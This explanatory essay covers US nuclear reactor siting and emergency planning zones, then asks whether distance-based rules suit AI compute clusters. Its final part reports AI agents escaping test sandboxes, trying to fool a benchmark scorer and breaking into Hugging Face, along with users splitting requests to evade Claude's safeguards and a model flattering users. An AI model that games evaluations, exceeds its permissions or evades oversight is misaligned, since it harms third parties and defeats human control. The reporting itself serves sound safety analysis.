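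Critics reply that cells repair much of the damage from small doses, and that modest differences in smoking or other exposures could explain a small effect in studies of workers. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection specialists, has advised against numerical estimates of risk for doses below roughly 5 to 10 rem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses the linear model to set protection standards but advises against predicting deaths by multiplying trivial doses by huge populations.

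I put more weight on the worker studies than on the lack of visible cases, because the linear model also predicts no visible cases. But 2 rem over a career is still 200 times a hundredth of a rem, so the model's accuracy at the lowest doses remains an assumption.

The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012) shows how much estimates of cancer risk can depend on whether small doses are counted. The study modeled severe accidents at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia, and found essentially no risk of early death from radiation. It calculated cancer risk with the linear model and again with cutoffs that ignored small doses, one of them at 0.62 rem a year. At Peach Bottom, the study assumed people could return home once their expected dose fell below 0.5 rem a year. The doses they then received at home added to their cancer risk under the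 linear model but not under the 0.62 rem cutoff. The cutoffs reduced some estimates by orders of magnitude. Because the study reported average risks to individuals within 50 miles, it does not show how many deaths might occur farther away.

If critics of the linear model are right that doses below some level do no harm, the harm from a reactor accident ends at the distance where the dose falls to that level, and a distance-based rule could in principle cover all of it. Under the linear model, there is no such distance because any dose carries some risk.

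### Weighing risks against benefits at denser sites

A company can already seek approval for a site in a more densely populated area under Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing route for reactors of any technology. Section 53.530, in eCFR's *Siting Requirements*, keeps the exclusion area, the low population zone and the 25 rem limit at both boundaries. But a site that fails the one-and-one-third test can still qualify if the NRC finds it acceptable after comparing the societal risks and benefits.

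The July 2026 proposal would extend this option to applicants under Parts 50 and 52, who could then justify a site even within a densely populated center of more than about 25,000 residents. It lists a larger population dose and greater economic losses from an accident as possible risks. As an example of a benefit, it cites the use of existing infrastructure at a retired fossil fuel plant, which may already have power lines and cooling water. The NRC has not yet written the guidance on how to compare the risks and benefits.

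Much depends on that guidance. In other cost-benefit work, the NRC values an avoided person-rem at about $5,000. Suppose a city site would add 10 million person-rem to the consequences of an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The site would then add an expected 10 person-rem a year, valued at about $50,000 a year. A shorter power line could easily save more than that. If the guidance uses expected values, most of the dispute will shift to the one-in-a-million estimate, which is hard to check for a design that has never operated. Expected values also give no special weight to the possibility of losing a large part of a city at once.

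Supporters see the present rules as a poor fit for smaller reactors. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes NRC Chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the wider proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". *Data center developers urge NRC to 'unleash' nuclear power* (Camacho, 2025) reports that the Data Center Coalition, which represents large data center operators, had already written to the NRC in August 2025 in favor of faster licensing and of advanced reactors closer to population centers. The companies wanted electricity, and their request was about where to put reactors rather than data centers.

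The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, was more cautious. In a summary of its comment on the whole proposal, McGuire writes that the NRC must keep the safeguards needed to protect health and the environment while it makes licensing more efficient. Opponents of closer siting have an older objection. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *Small Isn't Always Beautiful* (2013) that weaker siting and emergency planning rules for small reactors were not justified, because the case for their safety rested more on analysis than on experience. That objection is fairly strong against a test that depends on estimated accident probabilities.

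Public comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and the final rule is due in February 2027. In ANS's *Nuclear EOs* (2026), an NRC official counted 33 rulemakings in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year, and Nieh said that some final rules might miss the executive order's deadline. Until the NRC finishes this rule, an applicant under Part 50 or 52 must still meet the one-and-one-third rule or get an exemption.

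## How emergency planning zones were drawn and what they do

A large reactor in the United States has two emergency planning zones. Within about 10 miles, officials plan how to shelter or evacuate people before a radioactive plume reaches them. Within about 50 miles, they plan how to keep people from eating or drinking contaminated food, milk and water. These plans are meant to protect whoever lives nearby at the time of an accident, while siting rules limit how many people live nearby when a company chooses a site.

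Both distances go back to 1976, when state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the worst accident they should plan for. The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formed a task force, which gave its answer in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), known to engineers as NUREG-0396.

The task force looked at a range of accidents and asked how far from the plant it would help officials to have decided in advance what to do. It declined to choose a single accident because any choice would have been arbitrary. The possibilities ran from a mild accident that needed no planning outside the fence to the worst one physically possible.

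### The dose that triggers action

A protective action guide is the dose at which officials should act, based on what a person would be projected to receive without any protective action. In 1978 the guides for a passing plume were 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. The EPA still uses 1 to 5 rem, now measured as total effective dose equivalent (TEDE) over four days.

Collins and colleagues explain that the guides are far below the 25 rem in the siting rules because the siting limit is for judging sites, while officials use the guides to decide when to get people out of the way. A guide is not an acceptable dose, and people close to a bad accident may exceed it whatever officials do.

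The gap between the dose figures suggests a zone extending several miles from the reactor. Suppose a reactor just meets the siting limits, with a two-hour dose of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid at its exclusion boundary. Suppose also that the boundary is half a mile away, about the median for plants at the time. If dose falls with distance to the power 1.5, as in the older plume calculation, the whole-body dose drops to 1 rem at about 4 miles and the thyroid dose to 5 rem at about 7.5 miles. With the boundary at 1 mile, those distances double to about 8 and 15 miles.

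### Why ten miles

The task force then collected the accident doses calculated for 129 real reactors. The calculations assumed weather so unfavorable that doses would be lower 95 percent of the time. At 10 miles, the median two-hour dose was about 4 rem to the thyroid and 0.1 rem to the whole body. Doses beyond 10 miles did not exceed the upper guides at any site, but they exceeded the lower thyroid guide for about 30 percent of the reactors.

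Those calculations assume that the containment holds. For accidents in which the core melts and the containment may fail, Collins and colleagues used the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 estimate of the likelihood and consequences of severe accidents. They plotted the chance that, if the core melted, a person outdoors at each distance would receive more than a certain dose. The chance of exceeding the protective action guides was about 70 percent at 2 miles, 40 percent at 5 miles and 30 percent at 10 miles.

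The curve drops quickly and then flattens because it combines two kinds of accident. In a "melt-through", the molten core sinks through the containment floor, and the ground traps most of the material. The release to the air is in the thousands of curies, and doses generally stay below the guides beyond 10 miles. In an "atmospheric" accident, the containment bursts and can release hundreds of millions of curies. Doses may then exceed the guides so far away that moving the boundary from 10 miles to 15 or 20 would still leave many affected people outside it.

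The chance of a very large dose falls sharply at around 10 miles. The task force put the start of early illness at about 50 rem and significant early injuries at about 200 rem. It drew on a study that compared seven responses to an atmospheric accident, including doing nothing at first. The study averaged results over 91 weather sequences and assumed a uniform population of 100 people per square mile. Most of the early deaths were within about 10 miles. If people there began to evacuate within an hour, early deaths and injuries fell to roughly zero, while longer delays led to more deaths. Within 5 miles, prompt evacuation worked better than sheltering. Between 5 and 10 miles, sheltering in basements and then leaving could work about as well as prompt evacuation. Beyond 10 miles, the type and speed of response made little difference to the number of early deaths and injuries.

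That last result is the best argument for the 10-mile figure. It shows that officials can wait until an accident starts to decide what to do about people 12 miles away, though not that those people are safe. According to a one-page NRC summary, detailed plans within 10 miles would also give officials a base from which to expand the response if necessary.

The task force called its 10-mile figure a judgment, and its calculations do not favor 10 miles over 8 or 12. It wrote "about" 10 miles so that planners could follow roads, rivers and county lines instead of a perfect circle. It also considered basing the emergency planning zone on the low population zone. It rejected the idea because the size of a low population zone depends largely on a plant's safety equipment, and that equipment has failed in the accidents that worried the task force most. It chose a single distance for all large reactors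 instead.

Severe reactor accidents were considered unlikely at the time. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If 30 percent of melts led to doses above the guides at 10 miles, the chance of such an accident was about 1 in 67,000 per reactor per year, or a little under 1 percent for the whole country over the next 500 reactor-years. Collins and colleagues warned that these numbers were very uncertain. They also noted that severe reactor accidents were at least a hundred times less likely than the hurricanes and tornadoes for which states already planned, and that many flood plains had no required emergency plan. They described radiological planning as "a matter of prudence rather than necessity", and as partly a response to how the public saw radiation.

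Three months after the document came out, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two days into the accident, the governor advised the about 3,500 pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave, but roughly 140,000 people left. Very little radiation had escaped, but the confusion led the NRC to make the zones compulsory in 1980.

### Why fifty miles for food

Iodine that settles on pasture can reach people much farther away than iodine in the air can. A cow grazes over a large area and passes the iodine into its milk, and an infant who drinks the milk collects it in a very small thyroid. Collins and colleagues estimated that, for the same concentration of iodine-131 in the air, the thyroid dose from milk was about 300 times the dose from breathing.

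At the time, the guide for taking action on contaminated milk was a thyroid dose of 10 rem to a sample of the population. After a core melt, the chance of exceeding that dose was nearly 100 percent at 1 mile, about 80 percent at 10 miles and 40 percent at 25 miles. Under that guide, the task force would have recommended a zone of about 25 miles. But it had heard that the Food and Drug Administration was likely to recommend action at about 1.5 rem, so it doubled the distance to about 50 miles. The agency adopted 1.5 rem in 1982.

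The other reason to stop at 50 miles was that the wind would probably shift before a plume had traveled that far in a straight line, and many of the particles would already have settled on the ground.

Officials have days to act on food, and they don't have to move anyone. They can tell farmers to put cows on stored feed, and they can test or hold back milk at the dairy. The plans also cover dairies outside the zone that process milk from inside it. Planning for the larger zone therefore consists mostly of listing farms, water supplies and food plants and assigning people to check them.

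### An emergency from the control room to the street

Suppose a pipe breaks in a large reactor and the pumps that should cool the core do not start. The operators compare their instrument readings with a table of emergency action levels agreed in advance, each assigned to one of four emergency classes. From least to most severe, the classes are notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. In a general emergency, the core is badly damaged or about to be, and a large release beyond the site is possible.

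*Planning Basis for Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (Smith, 2023) lists three time limits from the NRC's rules. The plant has 15 minutes to classify the emergency once the readings are available, and another 15 minutes after declaring it to notify state and local officials. Once those officials decide to warn the public, the alert system should reach essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes.

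The plant's notification includes a recommendation, such as evacuating everyone within 2 miles and people up to 5 miles downwind. State or local officials decide what to do, because neither the company nor the NRC can order a county to evacuate. Sirens signal people to turn on a radio or television, where they hear whether to stay indoors or leave, and by which route. Many places now also send alerts to mobile phones. If the sirens fail, emergency workers drive the roads with loudspeakers.

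Whether people should shelter or leave depends on how soon the plume will arrive and how long the roads take to clear. Plants estimate evacuation times for different seasons, times of day and weather. A family caught in traffic under the plume can receive a larger dose than one that stayed in its basement. But the wind usually carries the plume over only part of the circle, and the plume is narrow near the plant. Collins and colleagues calculated that, in the slow wind used in the worst-case calculations, a person 2 miles downwind would have almost an hour before the plume arrived and could walk out of its path in about six minutes if nothing was in the way.

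Other accidents would leave much less time. The task force thought a major release could begin as little as half an hour after the accident started, and the plume could travel 5 miles in another half hour. The three official time limits add up to 45 minutes, so even if the instruments showed the problem at once, officials and residents 5 miles away would have a total of 15 minutes to decide what to do and do it.

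Inside an emergency planning zone, officials have decided in advance which readings will trigger which action, who will telephone whom, which school will take the evacuees and which deputy will stand at which intersection. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC calls the zone a planning tool that simplifies decisions when time is short or when several jurisdictions have to act together. Outside the zone, officials use the same guides but make these decisions during the emergency.

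The plan for the zone mostly requires communication, training and instruments. The task force did not want special fallout shelters, stockpiles of clean clothing or new medical facilities for the public. Residents do not take part in the exercises.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) checks whether state and local emergency plans for the area around a plant would work. It reviews the plans, evaluates full exercises (normally every two years), and reports its findings to the NRC, which decides whether the plant may operate. The NRC needs these findings only where a zone extends beyond the site boundary.

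That requirement can give a county considerable power over a plant. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that residents near the Shoreham plant on Long Island could not evacuate safely, and it refused to take part in planning. The state backed the county. The NRC changed its rules so that the utility could submit its own plan, and granted a full-power license in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to give up the plant. Shoreham had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

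### Chernobyl and Fukushima as tests of the zones

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, the authorities evacuated about 135,000 people from towns and villages within 18 miles of the plant. Critics asked whether the 10-mile American zones were too small. NRC's *Task CH4* reports that the agency's staff found no apparent deficiency in American planning. The Soviet response was generally effective, although officials seemed to have no site-specific plan. The staff thought American zones gave an adequate basis for expanding a response in the same way.

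The details support part of that conclusion. Most of the evacuation took place over several days, which is enough time for officials to widen the evacuation zone. The roughly 45,000 residents of Pripyat, about 2 miles from the reactor, waited about 36 hours to be evacuated. Most evacuees received less than 25 rem, partly because heat initially carried the plume high over the nearest towns. But about 24,000 people in the worst-contaminated areas received an estimated 35 to 55 rem. Under an American plan, Pripyat would have been among the first places to evacuate, so its delay supports faster evacuation near the plant more than it supports a wider zone.

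The evidence on food supports the NRC's 50-mile zone less well. Governments restricted food in the Soviet Union, Scandinavia, and Eastern and Western Europe, many hundreds of miles beyond any such zone. The NRC again answered that officials could extend their measures as needed. This is reasonable for food, since there is time to do so, but it also means the 50-mile line is a poor guide to where contaminated food might turn up.

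In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The government widened its evacuation order in steps to 20 kilometers (about 12 miles) in little more than a day, and told people out to 30 kilometers to stay indoors. Weeks later it ordered the evacuation of Iitate, a village about 25 miles to the northwest, where rain and snow had brought down radioactive material. The NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles away.

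The 50-mile advice was awkward for the NRC, which planned evacuations to 10 miles in the United States. In February 2012 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group opposed to nuclear power, and several dozen other organizations petitioned the NRC to enlarge the zones, with full evacuation planning out to 25 miles, some preparations out to 50 miles, and a 100-mile zone for food. They argued that Fukushima had shown that large areas could need protection and that improvising for millions of people would fail.

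The NRC denied the petition in April 2014. It said its advice to Americans had relied on limited information and pessimistic assumptions about several reactors and their stored fuel. It also said the Japanese had expanded their evacuation as conditions changed, as American plans allow. The petitioners had a point about scale, because a 25-mile circle has more than six times the area of a 10-mile one and, around some American plants, far more people. But Iitate needed evacuation because of what monitoring found on the ground over several weeks, so a standing order to leave within the hour would have been the wrong plan for it.

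Evacuation also has dangers. No member of the public at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness, but Japanese authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster. Many of the dead were older people who had left homes, hospitals or nursing homes. A wider zone could expose more frail people to that risk and put more cars on the roads ahead of the people living closest to the plant.

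According to a July 2025 NRC notice, a petitioner asked for rules to ensure that protective actions in a general emergency would likely do more good than harm, counting both the radiation and the hazards of the actions themselves. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, the NRC agreed to consider the issue in a rulemaking and acknowledged studies that linked long displacement to excess deaths among vulnerable people.

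### Zones that can end at the fence

The 10-mile zone was a generic distance for large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC has long allowed smaller zones. Smith notes that it approved 5-mile zones in the past. One was for Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado that produced 842 megawatts of heat. Its zone for food was also smaller, at 30 miles instead of 50.

In November 2023 the NRC turned these exceptions into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.160. It applies to small modular reactors that produce less than 1,000 megawatts of heat, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain facilities that do not produce power. The rule replaces many detailed planning requirements with tests of whether the plant can perform necessary functions, such as classifying an emergency and notifying officials.

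A companion provision defines the zone as the area where the public dose could exceed 1 rem TEDE over 96 hours and where prompt, predetermined action is necessary. The calculation accounts for how likely each accident is, how much material it would release and when, and the weather. One rem is the bottom of the EPA's range for protective action. If these criteria don't call for a zone beyond the plant's property, the zone ends at the fence. The company still needs an emergency plan and arrangements with local fire, police and medical services, but the NRC no longer asks FEMA whether the surrounding counties could evacuate.

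The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, obtained approval for this kind of zone before the rule existed. In December 2019 the NRC granted it an early site permit for small modular reactors at Clinch River, a 935-acre site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The permit allows two or more reactors with a combined output of up to 800 megawatts of electricity. The NRC accepted TVA's method for calculating the zone and granted exemptions for a zone that either extends about 2 miles or ends at the site boundary. TVA had not yet chosen a reactor, so anyone who applies to build there has to show that their design would release little enough radioactive material to qualify.

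Opponents of the change objected to the calculations and to losing the emergency plans. Timothy Judson, of the group behind the 2012 petition, told Public News Service (2020) that the plans were "part of the social contract with nuclear power". One NRC commissioner called zones that end at the site fence a radical departure from past practice. Supporters answered that a small reactor does not need the same size zone as a large one, because it holds a twentieth of the radioactive material and would release it slowly.

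That answer is partly right, because the original argument for 10 miles was about large reactors. But the 1978 task force chose its distance partly to allow for accidents in which the safety equipment failed, however unlikely the designers thought they were. A company that excludes an accident from its calculation as too improbable gives up some of that protection.

### The proposal to open the method to every reactor

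The July 2026 proposal would let any reactor use the 2023 rule, including large plants already operating. The NRC says it left large reactors out in 2023 because they already had a working set of rules and their owners had not shown clear interest in a new one. The proposal is not final, so the 10-mile and 50-mile zones still apply to large plants.

The changes would also generally set the radius of plume zones at about 2 to 10 miles. Reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat could, without an extensive analysis, have a zone that ends at the site boundary. Any plant could still request its own calculation. A 2-mile zone covers about 13 square miles, compared with 314 for a 10-mile zone.

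The NRC's main reason is that its severe-accident studies since the 1970s suggest releases from the reactors examined would start later and be much smaller than the *Reactor Safety Study* assumed. Officials would therefore usually have more time. The agency also wants to reserve automatic evacuation for accidents that could cause radiation sickness close to the plant. When the concern is a small increase in cancer risk, it would prefer that officials check actual conditions before moving anyone.

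The proposal also says that 1 rem is a planning threshold, not a limit that no accident may exceed. At doses below 25 rem, the calculated distance can vary by kilometers depending on the assumptions, as much as the whole radius of a small zone. The NRC concludes that applicants should not treat the 1 rem line as an exact boundary. A cautious reader could instead conclude that a small zone needs a generous margin.

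The 50-mile food zone would disappear. Plants would still have to describe how they would protect food and water, but not within a fixed distance. The NRC notes that officials can now map contamination with drones and geographic software, which planners in 1978 did not have. This may be the easiest of the changes to defend, given how far food restrictions spread after Chernobyl.

Applicants would no longer have to submit the response plans of state, local and tribal governments. They would instead describe how they had coordinated with those governments, and FEMA would not review the description. An existing plant that wanted a smaller zone would need those governments to agree before it applied. A county beside a new reactor whose zone ended at the plant's fence would have much less leverage than Suffolk County had at Shoreham, because the license would no longer depend on a finding that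 the county's plan would work.

The NRC says its distances would match international standards. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s precautionary action zone, where people act before any significant release. For reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat, that zone extends about 1.9 to 3.1 miles. But the IAEA also recommends a second zone for these reactors, out to roughly 9 to 19 miles, where officials prepare to shelter or evacuate people once they know more about the release. A 2-mile American zone would match the inner zone and leave preparations in the outer one to each plant's emergency plan.

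## How harm leaves a compute cluster

A distance-based rule can work only if the source of the harm stays in one place and the harm travels through something that dilutes it, as air dilutes a plume. Someone must also be able to estimate the dose at each distance, and people must be safer farther away.

A reactor meets these conditions imperfectly. Its core stays in one building for decades, so a boundary on a map stays in the right place. Engineers can estimate the dose at each distance, though they may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Air dilutes whatever escapes, so the dose generally falls with distance, and a family that drives away from the plume lowers its risk from radiation. There are exceptions, such as Iitate, a contaminated village 25 miles from the Fukushima plant, so a circular zone is a rough but useful tool.

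The chips in a frontier cluster stay in the building, and the data center's noise and exhaust fade with distance, as does the danger to neighbors if someone attacks the building. But the harms that lead people to compare AI with nuclear power come from what a model writes and does, and from copies of the model, all of which leave the building as data.

### Why distance does not weaken a message

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and nobody on Earth is more than about 20,000 kilometers from a cluster, measured along the surface. A message therefore needs about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. Real cables take less direct routes and the equipment along the way adds some delay, so the actual time is somewhat longer.

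A message can travel through 20,000 kilometers of fiber and arrive unchanged, although the light carrying it fades much faster than a radioactive plume does. Light in good fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, which leaves 1 percent of it after 100 kilometers. Without amplification, only 1 part in 10⁴⁰⁰ would remain after 20,000 kilometers. But cable operators install an amplifier every 50 to 100 kilometers, and the message consists of ones and zeros, which a receiver can tell apart even when the signal is poor. Error-correcting codes repair most mistakes, and the receiving computer can request another copy of any piece that arrives damaged.

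| Distance (miles) | Plume concentration compared with half a mile (1962 formula) | Time for the plume to arrive in a wind of 1 meter per second | Time for a message to arrive by fiber (seconds) | Share of the message that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 minutes | 0.000004 | All |
| 10 | 1/89 | 4.5 hours | 0.00008 | All |
| 50 | 1/1,000 | 22 hours | 0.0004 | All |
| 12,400 | Formula does not apply | Formula does not apply | 0.1 | All |

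A plume also divides its material among the people it reaches, whereas everyone who downloads a file gets a complete copy.

Factors such as the developer's safeguards, a user's lack of skill and a target's defenses reduce the harm from a cluster. Which factor matters most depends on how the harm leaves the cluster.

### Answers to people who misuse them

In the simplest case, a user asks a model for help with something harmful and gets it. The answer leaves the cluster as text or code, and the user does the damage elsewhere. The developer's filters may block the answer, and a user who receives it still needs the materials, money and competence to act on it.

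Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the most notable cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, which extend well beyond hacking. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the plan. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

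Anthropic banned the accounts, which stopped further answers, but the group had already built simulation software that runs offline and could keep using it. The range of such a rocket matters a great deal to people near the launch site, but the distance from Yemen to Anthropic's chips makes no difference to them.

Another group, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organizations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but others were in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. The group chose them for the information they held, and was particularly interested in drone makers. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. The victims' locations reflect the war in Ukraine and its suppliers, and would not help anyone locate the data center.

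Anthropic refuses service in some countries, which is a very crude distance-based rule. A Russia-based team that was building software for a swarm of armed drones got around this by sending its traffic through rented servers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is a model set up to take actions through software, often over the internet, without a person approving each step. Agents can send commands from a cluster to other people's computers and can do damage that no user asked for.

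In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as theirs, in August.

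OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access. But the sandboxes could fetch software from a shared internal store that could reach the internet.

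The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

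Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the software store, and some used the store to get onto the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the notes, and resumed testing on July 7. The Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes the company's own account. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize how much the agents were communicating.

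On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages, and eventually about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work among themselves. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how flags were obtained. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be searching Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Earlier coverage,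 such as Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for answers to the test.

On July 10 an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join the attack. By the afternoon an agent was running its own commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some noted that the attack was outside their assignment, and one wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized."

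The agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single part of its system. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

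The attack then faded when a large share of the agents, including all those coordinating it, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Nobody has fully explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16, still not knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

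Meanwhile, agents had been working their way into OpenAI's research systems, where they gained full control of a cluster and set off an alert on July 19. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down the workloads running that family of research models. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

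The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI drew on the outside investigation and the investigators relied on data from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also had to let AI agents do much of the reading, and the agents made mistakes. But Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events, and the company described an attack by a swarm of AI agents before it knew where they came from. The main events are about as well established as those of any recent computer intrusion.

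### What a 10-mile zone would have protected

A 10-mile emergency planning zone around OpenAI's cluster, with sirens and evacuation routes ready, would not have protected anyone on July 11. People in the zone were in no more danger than people in New Zealand, and they had nothing to shelter from.

The zone would not have protected Hugging Face's computers either. According to OpenAI, the agents took credentials from machines across four regions. Cloud companies usually put their regions hundreds of miles apart, so a 10-mile zone is unlikely to have contained more than one. Any machines inside it would have received the same commands as the others.

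A siting rule would have done no better. If it had forced OpenAI to build the cluster in a desert a thousand miles farther from Hugging Face's servers, each command would have arrived about 8 thousandths of a second later. The agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so the delay would not have noticeably slowed them.

From Hugging Face's side, the source of the attack appeared to move. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' early requests because they looked like bot traffic from an OpenAI server. The agents then sent commands through an application that another organization was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name. Hugging Face saw "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and could not tell whose they were. After a release from a reactor, by contrast, investigators would soon be able to trace the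 material back to the plant with monitors and a weather map.

Hugging Face became a target because it held data related to the test, and the agents got in because its users had exposed their credentials and its software had flaws nobody had found. It protected itself by fixing the flaws, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, all of which its staff could do from anywhere.

The number of barriers between an agent and its target, a different kind of distance, did matter. The internal software store was one step from the sandboxes, and agents were misusing it two months before they broke into Hugging Face. More barriers might well have stopped them. But engineers measure this distance in connections and permissions, and a single leaked password can remove several barriers at once. For this kind of harm, a cluster with no outside connection would be safely isolated even in the middle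 of Manhattan.

### Copies of the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the model itself leaves the cluster, and any later harm comes from wherever the copies are. The developer can no longer ban a user or be sure its filters are still in place. The main limits left are the cost of chips and the skill of whoever runs the copies.

Once a model's weights are released, the cluster that trained it matters little, as Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its own systems shows. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Someone planning an attack could have downloaded the same weights. At the time,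 Hugging Face could not say whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without safeguards.

In a case from Anthropic that is closer to real harm, a researcher in China was using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defenses, with a scenario that listed targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts, but it had no control over the other model.

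Neither example involves the theft of a leading developer's weights, so while they are evidence about copies in general, they don't show how likely such a theft is. Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic counts unauthorized distillation as misuse.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents used in July. If that is right, any boundary around OpenAI's buildings will contain a shrinking share of the hazard, even if none of the company's files are ever leaked or stolen.

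### One model in many businesses

A model can also cause harm without being misused or attacking anything. Suppose a bank in Ohio and a bank in Portugal use the same model to screen loan applications, and an update makes it misread a common document. Both banks start making the same mistake on the same day, because the error reaches them in the model's ordinary answers. A third bank across the street from the cluster is unaffected because it uses a different model. Staff checks of the answers, a gradual release of the update, or a backup model from another company can limit the damage.

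A mild case of such harm occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and too readily endorsed their doubts and impulses, a problem OpenAI's routine tests had not caught. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the withdrawal reached users as widely as the fault had. No one has a good count of the harm, which was probably slight for most people.

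In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all the agents were copies of one model, many acted on the same false idea about the scorer, and most of those on the message board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense to an outsider, and suggest that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models. The incident is suggestive evidence at best that copies of a model can go wrong together, because the agents were also persuading one another, whereas a bank's model in Ohio does not normally exchange messages with one in Portugal.

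Using one copy of a model to check another may not help much. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A business that relies on a model to review the same model's work could miss errors in a similar way.

Criminals already exploit shared suppliers. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group using Claude broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An investigator would have needed the company's customer list, not a map, to find out who was at risk.

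### Harm that is local to its target

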